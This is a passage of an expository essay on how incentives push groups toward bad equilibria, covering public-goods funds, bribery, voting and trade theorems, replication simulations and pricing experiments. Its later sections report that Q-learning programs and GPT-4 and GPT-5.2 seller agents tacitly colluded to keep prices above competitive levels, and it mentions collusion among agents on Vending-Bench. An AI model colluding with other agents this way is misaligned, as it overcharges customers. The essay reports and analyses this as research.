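| Doubles contributions, ignores false accounts | No | No |
| Doubles contributions, confiscates from owners of false accounts | No | Yes |
| Multiplies contributions by five, confiscates from owners of false accounts | Yes | Yes |

### Why compliant participants deserve the attention

Unlike most exploits, withholding tokens takes only self-interest, not special skill, so many participants may do it at once without hostility or coordination. They break no rules, so the operator has no grounds for expelling them, and monitoring for rule violations doesn't help much.

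AI agents strengthen the case for this threat model. A person rarely reads a whole fee schedule in search of an advantage, but a program can try thousands of permitted variations with little effort. It may also lack the habits of fairness that lead people to hold back. An agent instructed only to maximise its own tokens may keep everything where Ledyard's students gave generously, unless its training gave it a reason to share. The varying rates of collusion on Vending-Bench suggest that training makes a difference, but the designer of a public market usually doesn't choose which models enter it.

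Supervision is difficult even within one organisation. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) considers a supervising agent that hands out subtasks. Each subordinate has information in its working memory that the supervisor never sees, and checking its work takes resources. Economists know this problem from employment. In the paper's example, a mine owner can't observe whether a worker makes an effort. Under a flat wage the worker slacks, and the owner expects to earn $1,000. A $100 bonus for a rich find makes effort worthwhile for the worker and raises the owner's expected profit to about $1,433.

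Security researchers have also begun to assume an adversary who follows the rules. Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard Google introduced in 2025, lets AI agents from different organisations find one another and delegate tasks. In *A2ABREAK*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) analysed it against an adversary who has proved its identity, knows the whole specification and sends only messages that the specification allows. They define *full compliance* as satisfying every requirement marked "must" or "should" and switching on the optional safeguards. They count something as a vulnerability only if it defeats a security goal stated in the specification and no requirement of any strength prevents it.

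This adversary still intends harm, unlike someone who keeps 10 tokens, and it exploits a gap in the specification rather than a badly chosen reward. The definition is worth borrowing, though, because "nobody broke a rule" can hide that participants ignored sensible advice or left protections off. If a system fails with every safeguard on, its operators can't blame careless users.

### Bets and bribes from outside

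Ford and Böhme argue that it is a mistake to rely on rational participants in systems that anyone can join anonymously, such as Bitcoin, because an attack that loses money inside the system can be profitable once outside bets are counted. Suppose that breaking such a system would cost the attacker $5 million within it. The attacker can first borrow $100 million worth of the system's currency on another market and sell it. If the attack then cuts the price by 20%, the attacker can buy the currency back for $80 million, return it and keep $20 million, which more than covers the $5 million loss.

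The argument depends on three assumptions. First, anyone can join under a weak identity, so the police can't easily find an attacker. Second, the outside world contains enough money to bet against the system. Third, the system depends on participants' rationality, so some money-losing behaviour would break it or make it more likely to fail. Ford and Böhme conclude that under these conditions a designer gains nothing from assuming rationality and should defend against Byzantine behaviour instead. They describe the argument as an informal sketch and accept that it may not apply where participants have verified identities and can be sued or arrested.

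A smaller version of the problem affects even participants who obey every rule. In the fund that multiplies contributions by five, a participant finishes with 50 tokens if everyone contributes everything, but with 47.5 if they alone withhold. An outsider who offers 3 tokens for withholding can therefore make it the better choice, so the fund is incentive compatible only if no outsider pays participants to withhold. If one participant accepts the offer, the group's total falls from 200 tokens to 160, not counting the bribe.

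Karakostas and colleagues study bribes of this sort on blockchains, where accepting one means committing an infraction. If the briber pays whether or not the attack succeeds, following the protocol is no longer an equilibrium. Requiring deposits that participants lose if they misbehave can restore that equilibrium. But another equilibrium remains in which everyone takes the bribe, and sustaining it costs the briber less when the attack would do more damage to the price of the blockchain's currency.

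These results limit what a designer can conclude when a system passes a test against rational participants. The system may still fail once outside money changes the participants' utilities. A failed test is more conclusive, because it shows that participants who want only the ordinary rewards are enough to defeat the system's purpose.

### Participants who profit from failure

Some participants may want the system to perform badly. *Rational Adversaries and the Maintenance of Fragility* (Hirota, 2025) models an adversary whose payoff is the gap between what others could have achieved by cooperating and what they actually achieve. Such an adversary may do best by delaying a collapse, which Hirota calls *rational stagnation*.

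Suppose two players earn 4 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Each player also cares somewhat about the other's earnings. In Hirota's model, if players give each other's earnings less than a quarter of the weight they give their own, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. If they give them more than two-thirds, mutual cooperation is the only one. Between those weights, both are equilibria, so cooperation is possible but fragile.

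An adversary who triggers a collapse now gains 4, because the players get 4 instead of the 8 they could have earned. If the stakes double next year, the same collapse will be worth 8. If the players would otherwise leave the fragile range, the adversary would pay up to 4, ignoring other costs and the delay, to keep them there and keep cooperation possible for another year.

Rational analysis can accommodate such a participant as someone whose utility is highest when the objective fails. Designers should therefore ask who would benefit from a failure, and not assume that everyone wants only the advertised rewards. This doesn't show that such adversaries are common. Hirota presents the model as an "ideal type" rather than a description of real people, and suggests that a social media algorithm built to maximise engagement might follow the same logic without any hostility. He also distinguishes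 his adversary from people with ordinary vested interests, who want to keep an income they already receive. Vested interests seem the more likely explanation for most bad systems that persist, because that explanation doesn't require anyone to value other people's losses.

### Agents that make mistakes

AI agents sometimes do the wrong thing with great confidence, and experiments have measured how far they depart from rational play. *Treating autonomous agents as untrusted participants*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, points out that companies run AI agents with permission checks and approval steps because they expect errors. It asks whether an analysis of incentives should include a "fallibility term", the probability that a participant fails to choose its best action.

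In the threshold fund, such a term is easy to add. Suppose each of the two players mistakenly gives nothing with probability *q*. A player who gives 12 has 12 left and receives the 20-token reward if the other also gives, so it expects

12 + 20(1 − *q*).

A player who gives nothing keeps 24, so giving is worthwhile if *q* is at most 40%. With four such players, all of whom must give 12 to earn the reward, the limit falls to about 16%, because each player now depends on three others, who are assumed to err independently. A larger group of unreliable players may therefore be unable to sustain a good equilibrium that perfect optimisers could.

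Mistakes matter less in the doubling fund, where each agent does best by keeping everything, whatever the others do. If each of four selfish agents mistakenly gives all 10 tokens a tenth of the time, the group's average total rises only from 40 to 44, so failure is still the expected result.

Game theorists have also relaxed the assumption of unlimited computing power. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass's *computational Nash equilibrium*, in which no participant can gain by switching to another algorithm, after accounting for the computation needed to run it. This covers an agent that settles for a decent strategy because a better one would take too long to find, but not an agent that misreads the rules.

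### When a fine increases the behaviour it punishes

Designing for selfish people may also make them more selfish. The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock, and a teacher had to stay with any child collected late. After four weeks of observation, six randomly chosen centres began fining parents 10 shekels (under $3) per child for being at least ten minutes late. They removed the fine at the start of week 17.

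| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 (no fine) | Weeks 5–16 (fine at six centres) | Weeks 17–20 (no fine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled at the day-care centres that fined late parents, and it did not fall when the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated the experiment with records for each family and again found a rise that outlasted the fine. The increase was largest among families who had already been late most often. In a later online survey by other researchers, however, respondents given the day-care scenario reported less lateness when there was a fine. Survey answers are weaker evidence than parents' conduct, but fines may not always increase lateness.

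The usual interpretation is that parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a kindness they shouldn't abuse, and the fine turned it into something they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation in which the parents are entirely selfish. The original contract did not mention lateness, so parents might have feared something serious, such as losing their child's place. The fine suggested that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen, and removing it didn't bring back the fear. Gneezy and Rustichini say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

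On the selfish account, the experiment is consistent with the rational model and shows how easily a designer can misjudge what participants already believe about the rules. The fine was also small. In the paper's model, being late is worth more to parents than the fine costs, and the paper accepts that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness. The same reasoning applies to the doubling fund. Withholding gains a participant 5 tokens, so a 3-token penalty would not deter anyone selfish, though it might persuade generous participants that withholding was acceptable at that price.

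*Policies Designed for Self-Interested Citizens May Undermine "The Moral Sentiments"*, a review of behavioural experiments by the economist Samuel Bowles (2008), argues that incentives can signal that selfishness is appropriate and can teach people to be more self-interested over time, according to the abstract reproduced by Bownds (2008). UCTV's *Is it Time to Rethink the Idea of the Amoral Economic Man?* reports Bowles's later argument that policies that assume everyone is selfish can make that assumption truer.

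This is a good reason not to add penalties casually, especially where people already cooperate. But designers can test a system against selfish participants without telling participants that they are under suspicion. The hospitals' clearinghouse, for example, gives applicants no reason to rank strategically and doesn't fine anyone. Its designers allowed for self-interest in a way that honest applicants never have to notice.

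## What proofs and models say about drift

Proofs can show whether a degenerate equilibrium exists, and models of imitation or selection can show whether participants would move toward it. Neither can show how often real systems reach such an equilibrium, because that depends on how many of those systems fit the assumptions.

### The price of anarchy

The usual measure of the damage done by selfish choices is the *price of anarchy*, which Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1999. *When is selfish routing bad* (2017) defines it as the group's total cost in the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. A value of 1 means selfish choices do no damage.

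The standard example comes from the economist Arthur Pigou, who in 1920 imagined two roads between the same two places. *The price of anarchy is maximized at the percolation threshold* (2014) works through a version in which one road always takes the same time, say an hour, and the other takes *x* hours, where *x* is the share of drivers using it. The second road never takes more than an hour, so nobody gains by leaving it. In equilibrium everyone uses it, and everyone's trip takes an hour.

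If only a share *x* took the narrow road, the average trip would last

(1 − *x*) × 1 + *x* × *x* = 1 − *x* + *x*².

The average travel time is lowest at *x* = ½, where half the drivers take 60 minutes and half take 30, for an average of 45. The price of anarchy is therefore 60/45, or 4/3. This split isn't an equilibrium, because each driver on the wide road could save almost half an hour by switching. Each switch slows everyone on the narrow road slightly, but almost all of that delay falls on other drivers.

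On the same roads, with equally selfish drivers, the loss depends on the amount of traffic. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (2012) shows that with half of Pigou's traffic or less, the ratio of selfish to optimal total travel time is 1, because the optimal routing also puts everyone on the narrow road. The ratio peaks at 4/3 with Pigou's traffic, then falls toward 1 as traffic grows, reaching 8/7 when traffic is twice Pigou's.

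Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that, in any road network, drivers who choose their own fastest routes take at most 4/3 as long on average as they would under the best possible routing, if the time on each road is a constant plus a multiple of its traffic. Without that condition, the ratio has no upper limit. If Pigou's narrow road took *x*¹⁰ hours, everyone would still use it and spend an hour, but sending about a fifth of drivers along the other road would cut the average to 17 minutes. For large networks, *The price of anarchy is maximized at the percolation threshold* notes that there is no general rule for predicting when the loss will be serious.

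When participants earn rewards instead of bearing costs, the equivalent ratio is the best total divided by the equilibrium total. This ratio is 2 for the doubling fund and *m* for a fund with any multiplier *m* between 1 and the number of participants. The group therefore loses more to withholding when the multiplier is higher, as long as each participant still gains by withholding.

Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, apply the same reasoning to companies choosing AI agents. Two parties negotiating a contract each choose a strong, expensive model or a cheap one. One party can also add a tool that looks up market prices and improves its bargaining position. In the only equilibrium, both use cheap models, the tool is on, and each party earns 3.90. With strong models and no tool, they would earn 3.91 and 4.23. Madmon and Tennenholtz chose these payoffs for illustration, so the example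 shows that such a trap is possible, but not that real buyers of AI models are in one. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, caution that we have too little evidence to assume AI agents will behave as economic models of people predict.

### Two limits on perfect rules

Two theorems prove that in some settings no rules can remove every conflict between private rewards and the system objective.

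The *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem* applies to voting rules that always pick a single winner, without using chance, from three or more options that voters may rank in any order. Conitzer and Walsh explain in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* that every such rule has at least one of three defects: one particular voter always gets their way, some option can never win, or some voter can sometimes do better by misreporting their preferences. Few electorates would accept either of the first two defects, which leaves rules that sometimes reward misreporting.

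In one of Conitzer and Walsh's examples, three voters choose among A, B and C. The option with the most first-place votes wins, and alphabetical order breaks ties. One voter supports A and another supports B. The third prefers C, then B, then A. An honest vote for C creates a three-way tie, which A wins, so this voter does better by voting for B. The rules allow this, but if many voters reason this way, an option that most of them like can lose because each expects the others to abandon it.

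A single combination of votes is enough to make a rule manipulable, so the theorem doesn't establish how often such opportunities arise. Its conditions also allow exceptions. Suppose the options are tax rates, and each voter likes a rate less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction. With an odd number of voters, choosing the median favourite gives nobody a reason to misreport. A voter who wants a rate below the median can change the result only by claiming to want one above it, which raises the chosen rate and makes the result worse for them.

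*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves that, without an outside subsidy, no mechanism for trading one object between one seller and one buyer has an equilibrium in which the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more. This result, the *Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem*, assumes that each side knows only what the object is worth to itself. The two values are independent, and each can fall anywhere within a continuous range that overlaps the other's. Both sides are indifferent to risk and take part only if they expect not to lose by it.

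Suppose each value is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. A mechanism could make honesty the best choice for both sides by charging the buyer the seller's reported value and paying the seller the buyer's, since neither report would then affect the reporter's own price. But someone else would have to cover the difference on every sale. This subsidy would average about $16.67, counting the occasions when no sale takes place, and Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no smaller subsidy is enough.

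Without a subsidy, the best possible mechanism produces a trade only when the buyer values the object at least $25 more than the seller does. A simple procedure achieves this. Each side names a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's is higher. In equilibrium, a seller who values the object at $40 asks for $51.67 and a buyer who values it at $60 offers $48.33, so they miss a trade worth $20. The procedure misses 7 in 16 of the worthwhile trades, but these are the least valuable ones, so it still captures about 84% of the possible gains.

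The proof covers all bargaining procedures, including ones nobody has invented. For any equilibrium of any procedure, a designer can build a mechanism in which both sides report their values and the mechanism plays their equilibrium strategies for them. Neither side has a reason to lie, because lying would amount to choosing a worse strategy in the original procedure. So if perfect trade is impossible under every mechanism that gives neither side a reason to lie, it is impossible under any procedure. Economists call this argument the *revelation principle*.

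This theorem also depends on its conditions. If the seller's value can only be $1 or $4 and the buyer's only $0 or $3, a fixed price of $2 produces every worthwhile trade. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia show that perfect trade is also possible if the parties dislike risk enough. In *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency*, Gresik and Satterthwaite find that the inefficiency of the best mechanisms shrinks as the number of traders grows. The theorem therefore rules out perfect trade in small markets with private information, but it doesn't imply that markets generally work badly.

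### How imitation empties the fund

A model of drift needs a rule for how behaviour changes. A common choice is the *replicator equation*, which assumes that a strategy's share of the population grows when it earns more than the average, at a rate proportional to the difference. This could happen without anyone understanding the game, either because people copy those who do well or because those who do badly leave.

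Suppose a large population splits at random into groups of four in each round, and each group plays the doubling fund. A share *x* of people always give all 10 tokens, and the rest always keep them. A giver can expect 3*x* givers among the other three members, and so finishes with 5 + 15*x* tokens on average. A withholder finishes with 10 + 15*x*, which is always 5 more. The average over everyone is 10 + 10*x*. The share of givers therefore changes at the rate

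d*x*/d*t* = *x*[(5 + 15*x*) − (10 + 10*x*)] = −5*x*(1 − *x*).

This is negative whenever *x* lies between 0 and 1, so giving dies out from any starting point below 100%. If 90% of people give at first, the average person earns 19 tokens. As people copy the higher earners around them, that average falls toward 10. The equation doesn't show how many days or years this takes, which depends on how quickly people copy one another.

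The direction depends on the payoffs. If the fund multiplied contributions by five, givers would always earn 2.5 tokens more than withholders, and the same process would spread giving to everyone. Wang and colleagues' two-player threshold fund could go either way. Giving 12 tokens there gains a player 20*x* − 12 on average compared with giving nothing, so

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(20*x* − 12).

Imitation selects an equilibrium, but which one depends on how many people give at the start. Giving spreads if more than 60% do and dies out if fewer do.

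The model also assumes that people meet at random and can't choose their partners. If givers could find one another and keep withholders out, they would earn 20 tokens each while withholders among themselves earned 10, and giving would spread.

### Strong pay for what is measured

Incentives can also shift one person's effort from one task to another. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider an employer who can measure some parts of a worker's job but not others. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared teachers would neglect students' curiosity, creative thinking and writing to concentrate on the tested skills.

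In the model, an hour of work is equally burdensome whichever task it goes to, and people willingly do a certain amount of work without a bonus. Suppose a teacher on a fixed salary works 40 hours a week and divides them however the school asks, and the value of the week is the number of hours on tested skills multiplied by the number of hours on everything else. An even split produces 20 × 20 = 400. If the school then pays a bonus for test scores, only hours on tested skills earn extra money. The teacher may now work 50 hours, but spends all of them on tested skills, and the value falls to 50 × 0 = 0.

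Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best when, as in this example, the unmeasured task is essential. In less extreme cases, if the employer can measure one task accurately and the other not at all, the best bonus for an extra hour on the measured task is

*B*₁ − *kB*₂.

Here *B*₁ is the value of an extra hour on the measured task, *B*₂ is the value of an extra hour on the unmeasured task, and *k* is the number of hours the unmeasured task loses for each hour the bonus adds to the measured one. If unmeasured work is worth twice as much and each extra hour of measured work displaces half an hour of it, the best bonus is zero. But if doing one task makes the other easier, *k* is negative and the bonus should be larger than *B*₁.

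Employers who understand the problem will keep bonuses weak, so the model doesn't imply that organisations drift toward harmful ones. Holmstrom and Milgrom use it to explain why so many real contracts pay fixed wages. The harm arises when the people who set pay overlook what they can't measure, or don't care about it.

### Research labs that nobody corrupts

Quality can fall even if nobody responds to incentives at all. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, simulated 100 research labs that never cheat and never deliberately change their methods. Each lab has a level of effort, *e*, between 1 and 100. More effort produces fewer false positives but takes longer. In the main simulation, every lab detects a true effect 80% of the time, and it wrongly confirms a false hypothesis with probability

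0.8/(1 + 0.2*e*).

In each period, a lab starts a study with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ *e*. One new hypothesis in ten is true, and journals publish new results only if they are positive. These formulas give the following figures for a lab at the starting effort of 75 and a lab at the minimum of 1:

| | Effort 75 | Effort 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a study in a period | 62.5% | 100% |
| Chance of confirming a false hypothesis | 5% | 67% |
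| Papers per period | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| Share of papers that are false | 36% | 88% |

After each period, one of the older labs closes. The most successful lab in a random sample of ten then founds a new one, which inherits the founder's methods with occasional small random changes. Labs that happen to be less careful publish more and so have more descendants. Over a million periods, average effort fell to a low level and the share of false findings rose.

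The careless labs also publish slightly more true findings, because in the model, cutting corners doesn't make a lab miss real effects. The damage comes from the much larger number of false papers that readers can't tell apart from the true ones.

Smaldino and McElreath then had the labs in their model repeat published studies. When a replication failed, the original lab lost 100 times what it had gained from the paper. Effort still fell, though more slowly, even when half of all studies were replications. Careful labs could do better on average under these conditions, but some careless labs escaped detection by luck and got the highest scores. The model draws new labs from the top scorers, so these careless labs were the ones most likely to be copied.

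Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the simulation from its written description. They confirmed the main result but found a coding error in the original version. In the corrected simulation, labs first turn to quick, careless replications, which make up nearly all their work after about 730,000 periods. As effort keeps falling, new but unreliable findings become more rewarding and replication declines again, leaving the final outcome just as bad.

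The evidence from real research is weaker. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011. Power is the chance that a study will detect an effect that exists, and for small effects it averaged only 24%. It didn't improve over those five decades, despite repeated appeals from statisticians. It didn't get worse either, so the data fit methods that stayed poor better than methods that steadily worsened.

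The model's pessimistic result also depends on the assumption that effort improves only a lab's testing. In *The natural selection of good science*, Stewart and Plotkin (2020) let effort improve a lab's choice of hypotheses as well. Labs that make no effort pick hypotheses that are true 1% of the time, and for the most diligent labs the figure approaches 25%. Careless labs therefore waste time on poor ideas. The bad equilibrium still exists, but a second one appears in which labs work hard and report few false positives. For many settings of the model, more starting points lead to the good equilibrium than to the bad one. Giving every lab better hypotheses regardless of effort does not have this effect, because careful labs then gain no advantage from their effort.

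### When the same people meet again

The models so far leave out an important reason for cooperation. People who expect to meet again can respond to how others behaved. Suppose the same four participants play the doubling fund repeatedly, with no known final round, and see what everyone gave. All four give 10 tokens until somebody withholds, and then nobody gives again.

Let the *discount factor*, δ, be the value today of one token in the next round. It is lower if participants are impatient or if the game might end. Someone who keeps giving receives 20 tokens in every round, which is worth

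20 + 20δ + 20δ² + … = 20/(1 − δ).

Someone who withholds receives 25 tokens once and 10 in every later round, which is worth

25 + 10δ/(1 − δ).

Giving is at least as good if 20/(1 − δ) ≥ 25 + 10δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 20 ≥ 25 − 15δ, and therefore

δ ≥ (25 − 20)/(25 − 10) = 1/3.

Giving everything is then an equilibrium as long as a token in the next round is worth at least a third of a token now. The threat is credible because each participant does best by keeping everything once the others have stopped giving.

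This is a simple case of the *folk theorem*, so called because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) describes several versions. In the basic one, an outcome can be an equilibrium of an endlessly repeated game if the players are patient enough and each gets more than the minimum the others could force on them. In the fund, that minimum is 10 tokens a round. Full giving qualifies, and so does everyone giving 1 token and finishing with 11. Everyone withholding is also still an equilibrium. The theorem therefore allows many outcomes but does not predict which one a group will reach.

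The threat to stop giving is undermined when players know which round is last. Nobody has a reason to give in that round, so nobody can threaten to stop giving then. That removes the reason to give in the round before, and so on back to the start. Fudenberg and Maskin observe that people nevertheless often seem to cooperate in long games with a fixed end. One explanation is that players aren't sure the others are fully rational, so each player has a reputation worth protecting.

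### The same logic in a cartel

This reasoning holds even if cooperation benefits no one outside the group. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) applies it to firms that sell identical products at the same cost. Suppose two sellers keep their price high and share a profit of 10 per round. One could undercut the other slightly and take the whole 10, but the price war that followed would leave both with no profit. The same formula gives a threshold of (10 − 5)/(10 − 0) = 1/2. If both sellers value the next round's profits at least half as much as this round's, they can keep the price high without communicating.

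| | Each round if everyone cooperates | Round of deviation | Each later round | Lowest δ that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling fund, 4 participants | 20 | 25 | 10 | 0.33 |
| Doubling fund, 100 participants | 20 | 29.8 | 10 | 0.49 |
| Cartel, 2 sellers | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Cartel, 100 sellers | 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 0.99 |

Repetition can thus protect a shared fund or help sellers overcharge their customers. With *n* sellers, the threshold is 1 − 1/*n*. It rises with *n* because each seller gets a smaller share of the cartel's profit but could still capture the whole market by undercutting. In the doubling fund, the threshold never rises above one half, however large the group.

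Even so, the arrangement is fragile in a large fund, because a single lapse ends it. If each participant has a 1% chance of withholding by mistake in any round, cooperation survives a given round 96% of the time among four people, but only 37% of the time among a hundred.

Punishment must also deprive offenders of something that affects their success. Smaldino and McElreath point out that careful research adds to everyone's knowledge but doesn't help careful labs publish more than careless ones. Appeals to reciprocity may therefore do little in a field where hiring depends on publication counts.

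### Commons that people govern well

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described many communities that had shared pastures, fisheries, forests and irrigation systems without the tragedy Hardin predicted, some of them for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a regulation from 1517 allowed residents to send only as many cows to the shared summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, drew lots for fishing spots and then moved to the next spot each day, so that everyone had a turn at the best ones. If someone took the wrong spot, the fisher whose turn it was would notice.

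In the long-lived systems, it was clear who could use the resource, users had a say in changing the rules, and the people who monitored compliance were users themselves or answered to them. Penalties usually started small and rose with repeated offences, so these systems tolerated mistakes much better than the fund whose members stop giving forever after one lapse.

Besides repetition, these communities had rules, monitors and fines that changed what each user gained by taking too much, so their success doesn't show that a fund without such rules would survive. Ostrom also described failures, including fisheries elsewhere in Turkey. Her cases show that shared resources don't always end in ruin, but she chose them for what they could reveal about institutions rather than at random, so they can't show how often ruin occurs.

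## Experiments in simulated markets

The folk theorem shows that sellers can keep prices high without communicating, but not that they will. To find out whether they do, researchers have had pricing programs compete in simulated markets for hundreds or even millions of rounds. Because the researchers decide how customers behave, they can calculate the competitive and monopoly prices exactly, which is rarely possible in a real market.

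### The pricing game

Most of these experiments use the same game. Two firms sell similar products that cost $1 each to supply. In every round both firms set a price at the same moment, and each customer then buys from one firm, buys from the other or buys nothing. When the firms charge *p*₁ and *p*₂, the first firm's share of the customers is

e^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) ÷ [e^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − *p*₂)/0.25) + 1].

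The 1 in the brackets represents customers who buy nothing, and the 0.25 controls how strongly customers react to a difference in price. A firm that charges slightly more than its rival loses some customers but not all of them, as it would if the products were identical. With 100 potential customers, the formula gives these results:

| Prices | Units sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47 | 47 each | $22.30 each |
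| Both charge $1.92 | 36 each | $33.75 each |
| One charges $1.66, the other $1.92 | 62 and 22 | $41.20 and $20.00 |

When both firms charge $1.47, neither can earn more in a single round by changing its price alone. This Nash equilibrium is the competitive benchmark, and any higher price is *supracompetitive*. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge $1.92 for each product. At that price, 27 of the 100 customers buy neither product, compared with 6 at the competitive price.

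The last row shows why two independent firms might not stay at the monopoly price of $1.92. Either could gain $7.45 in a round by cutting its price to $1.66. If the other firm would respond by charging $1.47 forever, the firms can sustain the monopoly price as long as each values a dollar of profit in the next round at more than about $0.39 now, which is (41.20 − 33.75)/(41.20 − 22.30). Economists call it *tacit collusion* when expected retaliation keeps prices high without any agreement or message.

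Experimenters often report results as a price index:

(average price − 1.47)/(1.92 − 1.47).

The index is 0 at the competitive price, 1 at the monopoly price and about 0.5 at $1.70. It goes above 1 if the firms charge more than the monopoly price, which hurts them as well as their customers.

### Programs that learn from scratch

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) used this game to test programs that start with no knowledge of the market. The programs use *Q-learning*, a method that keeps a score for each possible price in each possible situation. Each program chooses from 15 prices and stores what both firms charged in the last round, so it has 225 possible situations and 3,375 scores. After each round, the program updates the score of the price it just charged. The new score is 85% of the old one plus 15% of a new estimate,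 which is the profit just earned plus 95% of the best score available in the next situation. In each round, the program either charges the price with the highest score or picks one at random to gather information. It picks at random almost every time early on, but only about 2% of the time after a million rounds.

The programs consistently learned to charge prices above the competitive level, though typically somewhat below the monopoly level. If one undercut the other, prices fell for a time, and then both programs gradually returned to the earlier price. Nobody had designed them to do this, and they couldn't communicate. Prices stayed well above the competitive level with three or four firms, but the gap shrank as the number of firms grew.

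One practical objection was that the programs took hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle down. A shop that changed its prices once a day would need centuries for that, although Calvano and colleagues note that prices began to rise much earlier. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) also discusses the second objection, that competitors could easily exploit a firm that used such a program, so a firm might never adopt one.

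Calvano and colleagues warn that high prices alone don't prove collusion. In a 2008 experiment by the computer scientists Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak, Q-learning firms chose how much to produce instead of what to charge, a set-up economists call *Cournot competition*. The firms produced less than the competitive quantity, which raised prices. But programs that had no memory and were set to maximize only the current round's profit produced even less. Such programs can't punish a rival or be deterred by punishment, so they had probably just failed to find the most profitable quantity.

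### Language models as sellers

Large language models (LLMs) avoid both practical objections because they are already trained and can handle many kinds of tasks. Fish and colleagues had pairs of agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 play the pricing game for 300 rounds. The researchers chose GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models that reliably found the best price when it was the only seller. Each agent saw both firms' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written in the previous round.

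Each agent's instructions were to maximise the user's long-run profit, with no mention of collusion, retaliation or price wars and no indication that the rival was also a program. The agents could not exchange messages, unlike the vending machine operators in Vending-Bench Arena, which emailed each other.

Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. Both told the agent to explore different strategies. The "profit wording" added that it should not "take actions which undermine profitability", while the "sales wording" said instead that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the profit wording led to higher ones, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to profits close to the maximum. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the difference, because when the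 researchers asked agents with the profit wording whether undercutting usually increases sales, all 20 answers were yes.

When one agent had the profit wording and the other had the sales wording, both still charged prices above the competitive level, but the agent with the sales wording charged less and earned more. The profit wording therefore put a firm at a disadvantage when its rival used the sales wording, even though the two firms did best when both used the profit wording.

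The researchers also added a statement to the sales wording that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. In theory, less patient sellers should find it harder to collude. But prices barely moved, and the agents mentioned price wars in their plans more often than before. Discussing the future, even to play down its importance, may have drawn more attention to it.

In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, using the profit wording.

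| | Average price | Price index | Average profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | $1.47 | 0 | $22.30 |
| GPT-4, sales wording | $1.69 | 0.48 | $28.60 |
| GPT-4, sales wording with a preference for earlier profit | $1.69 | 0.47 | $28.30 |
| GPT-5.2, profit wording | $1.79 | 0.70 | $27.20 |
| Monopoly benchmark | $1.92 | 1 | $33.75 |

On average, GPT-5.2 charged more than GPT-4 had with the sales wording but earned slightly less. Runs in which a pair charged far more than a monopolist would could explain this, because they raise the average price and lower the average profit. GPT-5.2's median price of $1.72 and median profit of $29.20 are more like those of a moderately successful cartel.

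### Planting a worry about price wars

Fish and colleagues tested whether an agent's written plans explain its prices or just accompany them. They rewound completed GPT-4 runs to an early round, replaced the agent's plan with a single sentence about avoiding price wars, and erased its other notes. They did this with three different sentences for both agents in all 42 runs, at each of rounds 2 to 13, which gave 3,024 new prices to compare with the originals.

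The planted sentences raised prices by about 4 cents on average, or 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. When the researchers erased the same notes but planted sentences about undercutting the rival, prices fell by about 4 cents. Erasing the notes can't alone explain both changes, so the content of the plan affected prices.

Worry about price wars probably isn't the whole explanation. Of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' original plans, only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those seemed to be about avoiding one. The test also covered only the first rounds, before prices had settled. The planted sentences had a smaller effect on agents given the profit wording, so Fish and colleagues suggest that this wording might make agents cautious even when their plans don't mention price wars.

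The test doesn't establish whether a price cut would have started a price war. The researchers looked for signs of this in ordinary play and found that agents tended to lower their prices after their rivals did. With the profit wording, a rival's cut of $1 was followed by a cut of about 10 cents in the next round. That is consistent with punishment, but a seller maximising only its current profit will also charge less when its rival does.

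### Forcing a seller to cut its price

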